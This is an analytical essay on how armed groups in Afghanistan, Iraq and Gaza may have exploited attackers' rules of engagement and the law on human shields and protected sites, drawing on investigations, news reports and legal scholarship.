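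*Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*, a teaching case from the International Committee of the Red Cross, reprints the public version of NATO's directive to its troops in Afghanistan. Troops could use air strikes or artillery against residential compounds only under "very limited and prescribed conditions". They could not enter a mosque or fire on one except in self-defense, and Afghan forces were to carry out any entry into an Afghan house. Commanders could still protect their troops if they determined that no other option would counter the threat. NATO withheld the conditions for bombing a compound and the options a commander had to rule out first, citing operational security.

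The general idea was public despite the deletions. New Politics' *Afghan Rules of Engagement* (2009) quotes a news report from June 23, before the directive existed, that McChrystal would soon order troops to break away from fights with militants hiding among villagers. Afterward, the U.S. Air Force's *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* gave an example from which fighters could learn where to hide: if Taliban fighters take cover in a compound, the coalition force can break contact and wait them out instead of calling for an air strike.

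NATO had a good reason to publish this much. McChrystal was trying to win over the Afghan population, and a promise to spare civilians could only reassure them if they heard it. But the exact conditions for opening fire were more useful to the Taliban than to civilians. A Pentagon spokesman made the same point years later in Task & Purpose's *What Mattis' New Rules Of Engagement Mean For The War In Afghanistan*. He wrote that self-defense would always be available, but that the military generally doesn't discuss how it defines self-defense at the tactical level because that could inform the enemy.

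Two later commanders revised the directive and again released parts of it. In August 2010, General David Petraeus required the officer approving a strike to determine first that no civilians were present, with two exceptions that concerned the risk to friendly troops. According to ISAF (2010), he also forbade subordinate commanders to add restrictions without his approval. In his version, which ISAF (2011) released in November 2011, General John Allen told troops to presume that every Afghan was a civilian, and every compound a civilian building, "until otherwise apparent". An insurgent who read all three versions could have counted on much the same restrictions in each.

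### Drop the gun and walk away

The most detailed complaints come from Marjah, a Taliban stronghold in Helmand province that Marines and Afghan troops attacked in February 2010. The Associated Press' *Troops* describes the tactic as the soldiers saw it. A man fires at the Marines from a compound, then puts his weapon down and walks out unarmed, possibly toward a second weapon hidden elsewhere. The Marines said they could not shoot him unless they saw him carrying a weapon or had personally watched him drop one.

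Lance Corporal Travis Anderson told reporters that his platoon had repeatedly watched men leave their guns in a ditch and walk off among the local people. An Afghan colonel, Shrin Shah Kohbandi, described militants who ran from the battlefield into a village and hid their weapons. "We didn't kill them and we weren't able to arrest them," he said. That summer, the Pulitzer Center's *Will Petraeus Change the Rules for Shooting Back?* (2010) reported that Marines in Marjah were still facing the same tactic, which it called "drop and go".

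Fighters in Marjah very probably did put down their guns and walk away, since an American platoon and an Afghan commander both described it. How often they did so is unclear, as the Associated Press noted at the time. Later accounts were less cautious. The Washington Times (2010), in an opinion piece that March, added that fighters taunted the troops and walked around with women carrying their weapons behind them, but gave no source for either claim. By 2017, Task & Purpose stated as fact that the Taliban "got savvy to the new rules of engagement" and exploited them.

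It is also unclear which rule the fighters were exploiting. The Associated Press described rules that would have let Marines shoot a man they had watched drop his gun, yet Anderson's platoon had watched men do that and let them go. The Pulitzer Center reports that under the rules Marines could not shoot unless someone shot at them first, even if they saw an attack taking shape. But the standing American rules also permit force against hostile intent, and an ISAF spokesman insisted that troops kept their right to self-defense.

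Some troops evidently followed a stricter rule than the written one. The Pulitzer Center describes a night ambush near Kandahar in June 2010, when American soldiers saw the enemy's muzzle flashes but held their fire because they thought they had to identify the man pulling the trigger. By the time an officer cleared them by radio to shoot back, the attackers had gone. A coalition spokesman blamed such cases on "perception", because troops had confused McChrystal's guidance with the rules of engagement, which had not changed. The Taliban would have seen only the hesitation. An opponent who learns by watching soldiers picks up the rule they actually apply, including their mistakes about it.

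Other escapes have little to do with the directive. On July 2, 2009, the date on the directive's released text, about 4,000 Marines and sailors began an offensive in the Helmand River valley, and hundreds of militants fled. Some of them "may owe their lives" to the new emphasis on limiting civilian casualties, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Marines push out militants*. The Spokesman-Review ran the same story under the headline *Taliban fighters escape in burqas*. The fighters had hardly had time to learn the new directive from experience. Their disguise relied on soldiers' reluctance to shoot women, as it would have under any of McChrystal's predecessors.

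### The ambush at Ganjgal

On September 8, 2009, two months after the directive, a column of 106 Afghan and American personnel set out for the village of Ganjgal, near the Pakistani border, to meet elders who had publicly disavowed the Taliban. According to the U.S. Army's *Battlescape*, an official account of the battle, fighters opened fire from a ridge, then from houses in the village and the surrounding hills. They had moved into the village through trenches that nobody had noticed. Three Marines and a Navy corpsman at the front were trapped in a courtyard. Captain William Swenson, an adviser to the Afghan border police, called for artillery, and for smoke to cover a retreat.

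He got little of either. The artillery fired four salvoes in the first hour, three of them ineffective, and then nothing from 6:39 a.m. until 4:15 p.m. Helicopters arrived at 7:15 a.m. The four men at the front, eight Afghan troops and an interpreter died, and an American sergeant died of his wounds a month later.

Long War Journal (2009) quoted a dispatch by Jonathan Landay, a reporter pinned down with the column, who wrote that commanders had refused repeated calls for artillery "citing new rules to avoid civilian casualties". Dakota Meyer, a Marine who received the Medal of Honor for his part in the battle, said on television that the Army had told Lieutenant Michael Johnson, one of the trapped men, that his target was too close to the village. The last words Meyer heard from Johnson were "If you don't give me these rounds right now I'm going to die."

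The Army and Marine colonels who investigated the battle found that McChrystal's directive had not caused the failure of artillery support, though officers in the fight had believed it did, according to Truthout's *Officers Absent as Afghan Ambush Killed Five US Troops*, a reprint of a report by Landay's news agency. The colonels blamed the officers running the operations center. Two majors were away from the center for much of the battle and left a captain from the night shift in charge for more than four hours after the shooting began. An officer also refused to divert a helicopter gunship that was minutes away, because the request hadn't gone through brigade headquarters and the aircraft was assigned to another operation. Before the battle, the planning of fire and air support had left out the appropriate people, according to DVIDS's *Ganjgal investigation findings released*.

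The investigators' own evidence leaves open the possibility that the directive contributed to the refusal of artillery. One of the majors gave several reasons for refusing it, including "proximity to the village", garbled radio messages, incomplete requests and uncertainty about where the friendly troops were. *Did Fratricide Fears Stop Fire Support at Ganjgal?* (2010) concludes that the officers probably worried more about hitting their own side than about killing civilians. Christopher Amore, a former Army platoon leader who quotes the redacted investigation in his law journal article *Rules of Engagement*, blames both the rules and their misapplication. He cites a finding that, although one reprimanded officer denied feeling constrained by the rules, "that perception clearly existed in the minds of" leaders during and after the battle.

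As written, the directive allowed commanders to protect troops who had no other way out, which clearly covered four men cut off in a courtyard. Disorganization probably caused most of the harm, since the rule on civilians doesn't explain why a helicopter was refused or why posts in the operations center were empty. But an overcautious reading of the directive probably contributed to the refusals of artillery.

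When Petraeus reviewed the directives in 2010, he concluded that they were generally sound but that some lower commanders kept adding restrictions, as he and Christopher Kolenda recalled in a 2016 article that the ICRC reprints. The Irish Times' *Petraeus clarifies rules on air strikes* reports a similar concern, that some troops had avoided calling in air power even when it was appropriate. He therefore stopped letting his subordinates add rules.

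The attackers may have chosen the village because they expected the Americans not to shell it, or simply because the column was going there. During the battle, though, they learned that the Americans couldn't use their artillery effectively. "We called in artillery, but we couldn't put it where we wanted to," Swenson told the Army News Service, adding that the enemy saw this as a deficiency and exploited it. As the artillery failed, the attackers moved around the column's flanks. They could exploit the failure whether it was caused by a directive, a nervous major or a bad radio.

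### What Taliban commanders said

American troops told the Associated Press that the Taliban were "keenly aware" of restrictions whose details were classified. Neither that report nor the accounts from the Pulitzer Center and Task & Purpose quote a Taliban fighter saying so or cite a captured order that mentions the American rules. In July 2009, the Taliban issued a rule book with 67 articles to their own fighters. Tabsir's *Terms of Engagement, Taliban Style* (2009), which reposts Al Jazeera's report on the book, describes limits on suicide attacks and advice to avoid civilian casualties. These rules cover the Taliban's own conduct and don't show that their leaders had studied NATO's rules.

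The best evidence from the Taliban side suggests that they changed tactics for a different reason, to reduce their losses. *Unbeatable* (Farrell, 2018) draws on interviews with Taliban commanders in nine districts of Helmand. In 2006 and 2007 their men tried to overrun British outposts with fairly conventional infantry assaults, and British defense intelligence put their dead in the thousands. The commanders then moved toward ambushes and homemade bombs, and three of them confirmed that losses were the reason. In October 2008 some 300 fighters attacked the provincial capital, Lashkar Gah, and air power killed about half of them. In 2010 the Taliban's military commission in Quetta ordered field units to avoid direct combat.

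Most of this change in tactics came before McChrystal's directive, and it was a response to the coalition's firepower rather than its restraint. Afghan guerrillas had already mined roads and ambushed convoys in the war against the Soviets. But fighters can respond to both firepower and restraint, and those who have seen 150 comrades die under air strikes have good reason to find out where air strikes don't fall. Farrell's interviews explain why the Taliban stopped charging at outposts, but not why a man would leave his rifle in a ditch in front of a Marine platoon. That makes sense only if he expects the Marines not to shoot an unarmed man, which he could expect of any army that obeys the law of armed conflict.

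Hardly anyone has compared the fighters' behavior before and after a change in the rules. Such a comparison would be difficult in Helmand, where British forces had fought for three years before the directive. Royal Air Force commanders said in AIN's *ISAF Adopts UK Air Rules* (2009) that the directive only brought the coalition into line with Britain's long-standing strict procedures. The rules for British aircraft therefore changed little.

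Petraeus's revision offers another test of whether the insurgents' hiding depended on McChrystal's wording, though a poor one, because Petraeus kept most of the protection for civilians. In October 2010, two months after the revision, Marines in Marjah still rarely saw an insurgent outside a gunfight, according to the Associated Press (2010). The rules changed more sharply in 2017, when Defense Secretary James Mattis dropped the requirement that troops be more or less in contact with the enemy before calling in air power. Aircraft could then strike Taliban fighters in camps and assembly areas. If the fighters had been gathering in the open because of the old rule, they should then have scattered. Task & Purpose reports that the Americans dropped more bombs, but not whether the Taliban changed how they assembled.

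### Why commanders accepted the risk

McChrystal told his troops in the directive that restraint would put them in danger, but he thought the alternative was worse. The Taliban could not defeat the coalition militarily, he wrote, "but we can defeat ourselves" by killing civilians and turning the population against the foreigners. Petraeus and Kolenda later wrote that international forces had reportedly killed 828 Afghan civilians in 2008, and that the Taliban used such deaths for propaganda and recruiting. The insurgents could therefore escape when soldiers held their fire and gain recruits when soldiers fired and killed civilians.

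Marjah's elders likewise welcomed the offensive beforehand but warned that their continued support would depend on how many civilians it killed, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Operation Moshtarak*. On the offensive's second day, two American rockets hit a house and killed 12. Brigadier General Sher Mohammad Zazai, who commanded the Afghan army in the south, refused to consider looser rules of engagement. He said the aim was to protect civilians, not to kill militants.

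Many of the soldiers who complained about the rules also accepted the reasons for them. Anderson said he understood the reason for the rules, "but it's so hard to fight a war like this". Staff Sergeant Christopher Whitman, a platoon leader in Marjah, said in a Pulitzer Center article that discipline was the only way to avoid the big mistakes that would lose local people's support. An unnamed soldier in the same article called the rules stupid and warned that "hesitation can mean death out here".

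The rules did not always protect civilians either. During heavy fighting in Marjah, a young Afghan ran toward a group of Marines. They shouted at him to stop, then fired a flare and a warning shot over his head. He kept running, and they shot him dead. Marine officers said afterward that he appeared to have been mentally ill and had panicked at the gunfire.

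## Legal investigations of human shields and protected sites

The fighters in Marjah hid among villagers who already lived there. A force can also bring civilians to the fighting, or stop them from leaving, so that the enemy will hesitate to shoot. A lawyer or UN investigator who accuses a force of using human shields has to show that it did so intentionally, so legal investigations are better evidence of exploitation than soldiers' complaints.

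### How a shield holds back an attack

Suppose a commander wants to bomb a house from which a mortar crew is firing. He expects the bomb to kill the crew and one neighbor, and he judges that proportionate. The crew then moves two families into the house. Destroying the mortar is worth no more than before, but the bomb would now probably kill a dozen civilians, so he may have to conclude that the attack would be excessive and therefore illegal.

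A commander may lose the authority to order a strike when human shields are present, even if he still thinks it lawful. Under the leaked American rules for Iraq, some strikes that might have caused 30 civilian casualties needed the defense secretary's personal approval. A defender who knew about that threshold could try to put enough people in a building to reach it.

Getting approval for a strike and watching a house to count the people inside both take time, and a short delay may be all the defender needs to escape. *At Any Cost* (2017), Amnesty International's investigation of the battle for western Mosul, Iraq, reports that residents described the Islamic State's fighters as a "ghost force". The fighters often fired from the roofs of houses, then escaped through holes they had made in the walls or through tunnels that linked the cellars, so a bomb that arrived half an hour later might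 hit only the family downstairs.

A defender who uses human shields may gain even if the attacker strikes anyway. In the Lieber Institute's *"Active" Human Shielding and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), the law professor Michael Schmitt and the US Army lawyer Alex Hernandez write that Hamas, the armed group that seized control of Gaza in 2007, exploits the presence of civilians either to prevent Israeli attacks or to have the world condemn Israel for carrying them out. Experiments have tested whom the public blames in such cases.

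Fighters who dress as doctors and fighters who use human shields both exploit protection that the law gives to others. Bouchié de Belle (2008), in *Chained to cannons or wearing targets on their T-shirts*, argues that using human shields is not perfidy, the legal term for feigning protected status in order to kill, wound or capture an enemy, because the shields really are civilians and nobody is deceived. Better cameras and identity checks help an attacker see through a disguise, but they make human shields more effective, because the attacker has less doubt that the people shielding a target are civilians.

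### What the law asks of each side

The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 banned using civilians in enemy hands as shields, after armies in the Second World War had forced people to stay at railway stations and power plants or to travel with military convoys. A 1977 protocol extended the ban to the whole civilian population. The ban covers both putting civilians next to a target and putting a target among civilians. Israel and the United States never joined the protocol, but Schmitt and Hernandez think that customary law imposes the same ban on everyone, in civil wars as well as wars between states.

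Intent is hard to prove in human shield cases because lawful and unlawful uses of a building can look the same from outside. The ICRC's *Rule 97. Human Shields*, part of the Red Cross's study of customary law, defines the use of human shields as deliberately putting civilians and military objectives together with the specific aim of preventing attacks on those objectives. According to Schmitt and Hernandez, fighters in a city may lawfully use an ordinary apartment building to mount an ambush, store supplies or run a command post, but they break the law if they choose the building because they hope the families inside will stop the enemy from attacking it.

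Investigators therefore have to infer the motive from the circumstances. Bouchié de Belle quotes another lawyer's example of civilians who gather on a militarily useful bridge to protest against the bombing of other bridges. Their government probably doesn't intend to use them as shields. But if they camp there for a long time and the authorities do nothing to move them, it probably does.

An attacker keeps his legal duties even when the defender breaks the ban on human shields. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law states that the attacker must still distinguish civilians from fighters, take precautions and respect proportionality. He may attack a shielded target if the expected harm isn't excessive, but he has to count the shields as part of that harm. Counting them seems right at least for hostages, who have broken no law.

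Hospitals have more protection than houses. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, a civilian hospital loses its protection only if somebody uses it, outside its humanitarian duties, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. Treating wounded fighters and storing small arms taken from them don't count as such acts. The enemy must also normally give a warning and a reasonable time to comply, and may attack only if the warning goes unheeded. Even then, the attacker must weigh the expected deaths of patients and staff.

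Any fighters inside learn from the warning when to leave. An attacker who obeys the rule may get them out of the hospital but will often lose the chance to kill or capture them there.

### Volunteers and discounts

Some people choose to act as shields. During NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999, civilians stood on Belgrade's bridges to protect them. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Iraqi government encouraged foreign pacifists to station themselves at refineries and power stations, but most had come to protect civilian property and soon left the country.

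Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must count voluntary human shields when judging proportionality. Schmitt and Hernandez hold that genuine volunteers take a direct part in hostilities, which is also the American and Israeli position. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they do this, so the attacker can leave them out of the proportionality judgment. Bouchié de Belle holds that volunteers remain civilians and count in full. According to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, a Red Cross study takes a middle position, that volunteers may be taking a direct part if they physically obstruct an attack. A crowd blocking a tank's path might meet this test, but a crowd on a roof can't physically stop a bomb.

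Israel's Supreme Court has ruled that people who shield fighters "of their own free will" take a direct part in hostilities, while those forced to do it are victims. The guide objects that commanders can't reliably tell the two apart during a war. The same court gave a good reason for this doubt in 2005, when it reviewed an Israeli procedure in which soldiers asked a Palestinian to warn his neighbors before an arrest. It held that his consent would often not be real, because he could hardly be expected to refuse an occupying army. A family is in much the same position when armed men ask them to stay on the roof.

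Another proposal is to count involuntary shields when judging proportionality, but to give them less weight than other civilians. The Israeli legal scholar Yoram Dinstein has argued that a judgment about excessive casualties must make allowances when the defender has deliberately put civilians in the way, because otherwise the defender benefits from breaking the law. Bouchié de Belle disagrees and would apply the proportionality rule in the ordinary way.

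The argument for discounting human shields is partly about incentives, which depend on how easily the defender can find more people. Suppose destroying a target would justify at most six civilian deaths. (The law sets no such numbers.) The defender needs seven shields to protect the target if each counts in full, and 13 if each counts as half. A defender who struggles to find seven may give up using shields, but one who controls a city can easily take six more people. The discount then leaves the target as safe as before while putting almost twice as many civilians in danger.

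### The Islamic State in Mosul

Iraqi forces and a US-led coalition retook Mosul from the Islamic State between October 2016 and July 2017. The *Report on the Protection of Civilians*, by the UN mission in Iraq (UNAMI) and the UN human rights office, draws on investigations of more than 650 incidents. The investigators cross-checked accounts against independent sources unless they stated otherwise. They could not reach many of the places involved, and some witnesses were too frightened to talk.

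The Islamic State reportedly forced thousands of civilians into areas where it was fighting, to put them between its men and the Iraqi army. The abductions began on October 17, the first day of the offensive. That month, a UN spokeswoman quoted in The Express Tribune cited credible reports that the group had taken nearly 8,000 families, of about six people each, and had shot many of those who refused to go.

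Amnesty International interviewed 151 people from west Mosul, chosen at random from those who had left after February 2017. Their accounts agree with the UN's. Islamic State fighters welded some families' doors shut and rigged others with booby traps. They killed people who tried to flee and hung the bodies in public. One man saw four of his neighbors hanging from an electricity pylon. As the Islamic State lost ground, the remaining civilians crowded together, and residents regularly described sheltering in groups of 15 to 100 in a single house.

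Seizing thousands of people, moving them and keeping them from escaping is strong evidence of deliberate shielding. It took men whom the besieged force badly needed elsewhere, and the density of the city can't explain it. Shielding was probably not the only motive. The UN investigators thought the group also wanted to increase civilian casualties. It abducted former members of the Iraqi security forces partly because it feared they would help the other side, and it declared residents of recaptured districts legitimate targets because they had not fought the army.

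The attackers' restraint was public knowledge. The Iraqi government had adopted a plan that gave priority to protecting civilians, and the president reminded the armed forces to protect them on the day the offensive began. The Islamic State can't have learned about this restraint by watching the offensive, since it was already abducting people on the first day. It may have learned from earlier battles in Ramadi and Fallujah or relied on common knowledge of the law. Neither investigation quotes an Islamic State order that gives the reason for the abductions.

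Civilians can deter an attack only if the attacker knows they are there. On March 17, 2017, an air strike in the al-Jadida district killed 105 civilians and left another 36 unaccounted for. The US military's investigation concluded that the coalition had not known that civilians were in the building. If the Islamic State wanted the crowded houses of west Mosul to deter air strikes, hiding the occupants from view undermined that aim and made them more likely to be killed.

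The threat of prosecution was also weak. The statute of the International Criminal Court lists the use of human shields as a war crime only in wars between states, Iraq had not joined the court, and Iraqi courts had no jurisdiction over international crimes.

### Hamas and the captured manual

Israel has long accused Hamas of using the people of Gaza as human shields, and Schmitt and Hernandez treat the accusation as established. They cite fighters who deliberately travel among civilians and operate from residential buildings. But Gaza had about two million people in 140 square miles when the war began in October 2023, so any group that fights there will fight near civilians. Proof of shielding requires more, such as evidence that fighters moved families toward a target, kept them from leaving, or passed over an equally good empty building.

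In August 2014, during an earlier war in Gaza, the Israeli military published excerpts from what it said was a Hamas manual on urban warfare, captured from the group's brigade in the Shuja'iya district. According to the excerpts, Israeli soldiers and commanders must limit their use of weapons and tactics that cause unnecessary harm to people and civilian buildings, which makes it hard for them to make full use of their firepower, especially artillery. The excerpts also say that the presence of civilians makes it hard for an advancing force to open fire, and that destroying homes makes residents hate the attackers and support the defenders.

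The captured manual mentions the enemy's restraint, and no such document is available for North Vietnam or the Taliban. If the manual is genuine, it is good evidence that part of Hamas's armed wing had studied that restraint and saw an advantage in it. It also fits the idea that a defender can gain whether or not the attacker holds back.

But Israel was a party to the war, and it chose which pages to publish. The excerpts describe the enemy's difficulties but contain no instruction to bring civilians to a target or keep them there. Any officer preparing to defend a city would want to know what limits the attacker's artillery. Those limits come from the public law of armed conflict, so the manual isn't evidence that Hamas had discovered Israel's secret rules of engagement.

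UN investigators have found less than Israel alleges about the present war. The *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry* (2025) examines attacks on schools, universities, and religious and cultural sites. The UN Human Rights Council created the commission to investigate violations by all sides in Israel and the Palestinian territories. The commission makes a finding when there are "reasonable grounds" for it, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

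By February 2025, Israeli attacks and other fighting had directly hit 403 of Gaza's 564 school buildings. Israel said it attacked schools to hit Hamas fighters and command centers, and it sometimes published photographs of weapons or the names of the men it was targeting. The commission could not check these claims because it had no access to the sites and Israel did not answer its requests. The commission verified one case in which Hamas used a school for military purposes. In July 2024, Hamas released a video of its fighters planting at least two bombs in a boys' school in Gaza City and later setting them off as Israeli forces approached.

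The fighters clearly used the school, a protected site, for military purposes, but this is poor evidence of shielding. They were preparing an ambush that would have worked only if Israeli soldiers came to the school. Nothing in the commission's account suggests that the fighters expected the building to keep Israeli forces away.

The commission also found several cases in which Israeli forces used schools and universities as bases or staging areas. At one campus of Al-Azhar University, they stored munitions and vehicles and set up a synagogue. The commission could verify only one case against Hamas, and Hamas had supplied the video. The difference in verified cases does not show that Israeli forces used such sites more often, because their use was easier to document. Satellites can photograph military vehicles parked on a campus but not three men with rifles in a school basement, and Israeli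 soldiers posted many videos of themselves.

### Israeli forces and Palestinian detainees

The evidence that Israeli forces have used Palestinians as shields is more direct, because those Palestinians can describe it and some soldiers have confirmed it. The UN Commission of Inquiry's *Treatment of detainees and hostages and attacks on medical facilities and personnel* (2024) finds that Israeli forces did so several times and that this was a war crime. In the West Bank, they drove detainees on the hoods of military vehicles during a gunfight. In Gaza, they forced detainees to enter tunnels and buildings ahead of the soldiers.

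Schmitt and Hernandez report that in October 2024 The New York Times reached a similar conclusion about Gaza. The newspaper described detainees who had to film inside tunnels, enter mined buildings and move objects that might be booby-trapped. In one incident, soldiers reportedly made a handcuffed 17-year-old walk through rubble in Khan Younis to look for explosives. A soldier told CBS News that his commander had ordered the unit to send civilians into buildings instead of dogs, and had repeated the order when the men protested. Al-Haq (2025), a Palestinian human rights organization, and other groups have reported a pattern of such incidents, some involving children.

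The Israeli military replies that its orders strictly prohibit the practice, and it has opened criminal investigations. Schmitt and Hernandez consider the number of reports "especially troubling" but say it is uncertain how widespread or systematic the practice was.

Most of these cases differ from the alleged shielding by Hamas because they don't rely on the enemy's restraint. A booby trap will kill a civilian as readily as a soldier, so a soldier who sends a detainee into a mined house is only shifting the risk to the detainee. The detainees on the vehicles are closer to human shields in the ordinary sense, since a Palestinian gunman might hold his fire to spare another Palestinian. If the soldiers counted on that, they were exploiting an unwritten rule of conduct.

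### The dispute over Gaza's hospitals

By July 2024, the World Health Organization had recorded 498 Israeli attacks on health care in Gaza, which killed 747 people directly. Israel said that Hamas used more than 85 percent of the major medical facilities for terrorist operations. It alleged that fighters stored weapons and held hostages in hospitals, fired from them, and ran headquarters in tunnels underneath. Hamas and the senior medical staff whom investigators interviewed denied this.

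The UN Commission of Inquiry examined four hospitals in 2024. At Awdah Hospital and the Turkish-Palestinian Friendship Hospital, it found no evidence that Palestinian armed groups were carrying out military activity when Israel attacked. Israeli forces later occupied the Turkish hospital, which had been Gaza's only dedicated cancer hospital, and used it as a base.

The evidence about Shifa, a large hospital in Gaza City, was mixed. The commission confirmed that there was a tunnel and a shaft on the grounds, but not that anyone had used them for military purposes. It verified information that members of armed groups had driven into the hospital in Israeli military vehicles stolen during the attack of October 7, 2023. It could not verify Israel's claims that it had found weapons there and at Nasser Hospital in Khan Younis. It found no sign of a military presence in the departments that Israel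 shelled in November 2023, which included the maternity ward and intensive care. In March 2024, Israeli forces and Palestinian fighters fought on the hospital grounds while thousands of civilians were there, and the commission held that both sides had broken the law.

The UN panel's report concluded that all four hospitals were legally immune when Israel attacked them. Israel's mission in Geneva called the accusations outrageous and said the report ignored "terror-infested" medical facilities, according to JNS's *UN panel accuses Israel of 'deliberate' attacks on medical staff*.

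Much of this disagreement is about what to conclude when outsiders can't check the evidence. The commission's failure to verify Israel's claims doesn't show that they were false, since Israel denied it the information it would have needed. But the law requires an attacker to presume that a hospital is protected unless he has information that it isn't, and a government that keeps such information secret can hardly expect outsiders to take its word. Israel may have had good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting informers, but it would still need evidence about the particular hospital at the time of the attack.

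Even a valid reason for attacking a hospital would not remove the duty to warn. The commission found that Israel issued evacuation orders but sometimes gave hospitals only a few hours to move hundreds of patients and did not help them leave safely. Staff could not move some patients without endangering the patients' lives. A short warning without help lets healthy fighters leave, while patients the rule is meant to protect remain inside.

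In June 2026, the UN Commission of Inquiry (2026) concluded on reasonable grounds that Hamas's Sahm Unit, a plainclothes force that punishes alleged thieves and collaborators, had interrogated and abused Palestinians at Nasser Hospital in 2024 and 2025. In October 2025, unit members beat one man with a metal pipe until he confessed to selling tobacco illegally, and smashed another man's legs with a cement block. A witness described further beatings and a gunfight in which Hamas members fired from inside the hospital at the family of a man they had shot. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières suspended its non-essential work at the hospital in January 2026. It said that since the ceasefire its staff had seen armed, masked men in parts of the complex and suspected that weapons were moving through it.

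The commission nevertheless held that the hospital would have kept its protection, because the Sahm Unit was harming Palestinians and not Israel, so its conduct did not amount to "acts harmful to the enemy". This reading is sensible. Patients shouldn't lose their protection because policemen are torturing a tobacco seller in the next building. The boundary is less clear when the unit interrogates somebody about helping Israel, since hunting for informers is part of fighting a war. One of the men it beat at the hospital was accused partly of supporting Israel, though the main charge was drug trafficking. Weapons on their way to fighters would make a stronger case for loss of protection than the beatings do, but Médecins Sans Frontières only suspected that such weapons were there.

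It is hard to tell whether Hamas's men used the hospital because of its legal protection. Israel had killed hundreds of Hamas police and security personnel elsewhere in Gaza, so they had reason to look for somewhere safer. UN investigators had also reported that Hamas interrogated people in hospitals during the wars of 2008–09 and 2014. But Israel had already raided Nasser and Shifa, so men relying on its restraint might have picked another building. The unit may simply have wanted a place with rooms, electricity and a crowd.

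The commission and its critics have both taken positions on who is to blame for the wider war. Dina Rovner of UN Watch, which monitors the UN, accuses the commission of "a persistent bias against Israel" in *Legal Analysis of the Pillay Commission's June 2026 Report* (2026). Israel called another commission report that month, on harm to children in Gaza, a "libellous sham" and accused it of ignoring Hamas's tactics, according to The National's *UN report accuses Israel of war crimes against children in Gaza* (2026). The charge of bias is a reason to check the commission's legal conclusions carefully. It is less damaging to the findings about Nasser Hospital, which are unfavorable to Hamas and rest partly on videos of the beatings.

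### Loosening the rule or keeping it

If human shields work because attackers hold back, one response is to hold back less. Supporters of this approach argue that defenders will stop collecting civilians once doing so no longer protects them, so a harsher rule might save lives in the long run. The battle for Mosul is a rough test of this argument because the attackers fought differently in the two halves of the city.

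In the east, the attackers mostly limited air strikes to targets they had selected in advance. Iraq's Counter-Terrorism Service, the elite force that led the assault, had orders to fight its way in without relying on close air support. Amnesty International cites estimates that 4,000 to 6,000 of the service's 8,000 troops were killed or wounded. In the west, the attackers relied much more on artillery, mortars, improvised rockets and a wide range of weapons fired from aircraft. UNAMI attributes 40 civilian casualties to air strikes in the fight for the east and 700 in the fight for the west.

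The Islamic State went on trapping civilians after the attackers became less careful, and packed them more tightly as its territory shrank. This is evidence against the idea that looser rules quickly end shielding, but it is far from a clean test, because the fighters in the west had nowhere left to retreat to and the attackers still professed to spare civilians. One battle also cannot show whether a lasting reputation for ignoring shields would discourage the next armed group from using them.

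That kind of reputation wouldn't discourage a group that wants civilians to die. The UN investigators thought the Islamic State wanted this, and Schmitt and Hernandez attribute a similar motive to Hamas when they write that it seeks to have Israel condemned. Such a group gains more from its captives when the attacker's rules are loose. The incentive argument is stronger for a defender who values his civilians' lives, or at least depends on their support, but he is also less likely to chain them to a target.

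Attackers who keep the rule can also suffer heavy losses, as the Counter-Terrorism Service did. An attacker can reduce these losses by changing tactics without changing the rule. He can use smaller and more accurate weapons, wait for fighters to come out, as NATO's directive suggested for Afghan compounds, or open a way for civilians to escape. Amnesty's main complaint about west Mosul was that the attackers knew how the Islamic State was using civilians but kept using weapons too crude for crowded streets. It documented 45 attacks, which killed at least 426 civilians.

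In April 2017, the Iraqi air force also dropped leaflets on west Mosul advising people to lock their doors, keep to one family per house, and sneak out if fighters used their home for an attack. Residents ridiculed this advice. They had no control over where the fighters went, and the Islamic State threatened to kill anyone who picked up a leaflet.

On May 15, new leaflets told residents not to use cars or motorcycles for any reason, because Iraqi forces would target any vehicle from that evening on. The fighters had been moving in civilian cars, so they would have lost their disguise if every resident had obeyed. But the fighters could also read the leaflets and go on foot, while a father who had been too scared to pick one up might still put his wounded child in the car, and a warning of this kind doesn't make his car a lawful target.

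### When the label becomes an excuse

Critics worry that the term "human shield" is now used to excuse killing civilians. Neve Gordon and Nicola Perugini, who have written a history of human shields, argue that armies now apply the term to people who have simply stayed in their homes near the fighting. If everyone in a besieged city counts as a shield, the defender appears responsible for every death, and the attacker's choice of weapon hardly seems to matter.

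Some of the evidence from Gaza supports this worry. According to the UN Commission of Inquiry, Israeli statements described several air strike targets as "former schools", although many of the schools Israel attacked were sheltering displaced families. Israeli forces demolished Israa University's campus in January 2024 and said the following month that a tunnel connected it to a hospital. The commission compared Israeli maps and found that the spot marked as Israa was a campus of a different university. It suspected an attempt to justify the demolition after the fact.

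The objection shows that people misuse the term, but not that deliberate shielding is rare or that investigators should stop looking for it. The families behind welded doors in Mosul were human shields by any definition, and those who used them that way committed a crime. Dropping a particular bomb on their house could also have been a crime, because the attacker still had to consider how many people were inside and whether a smaller weapon would do.

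## Conflict statistics: did tighter rules help insurgents?

A restrictive rule can let a gunman escape and still leave soldiers safer overall if it prevents other attacks on them. Because this can't be judged from single incidents, researchers have used records of attacks, deaths and tips from Iraq and Afghanistan, which cover thousands of incidents.

### American deaths after 2009

Critics of the 2009 rules in Afghanistan often cite the death toll. The Washington Times (2013) reported that 499 Americans died there in 2010, about three times as many as in 2008, while the number of troops roughly doubled, from 40,000 to 85,000. Wayne Simmons, a commentator, told the newspaper it was "no accident nor a coincidence" that casualties had more than doubled between January 2009 and August 2010.

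The rules could have raised deaths by leaving troops more exposed in ambushes when they couldn't get air strikes or artillery, and by letting fighters escape who could come back and plant bombs. John Bernard, a retired Marine sergeant, warned members of Congress from Maine in the summer of 2009 that the Taliban had new safe havens among civilians. Weeks later, his son Joshua, a Marine lance corporal, died in an ambush in southern Afghanistan.

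But the war was already getting worse before General McChrystal issued his directive in July 2009. Felter and Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, cite NATO figures comparing the first five months of 2009 with the same months of 2008. Total attacks rose by 21 to 78 percent, depending on the region. Complex attacks, which involve more than one kind of weapon or more than 20 insurgents, rose by 152 percent. McChrystal tightened the rules partly because the war was going badly, so one would expect deaths to rise afterward even if the rules did no harm. Simmons's dates also start six months before the directive, in midwinter, and end at the height of the summer fighting season.

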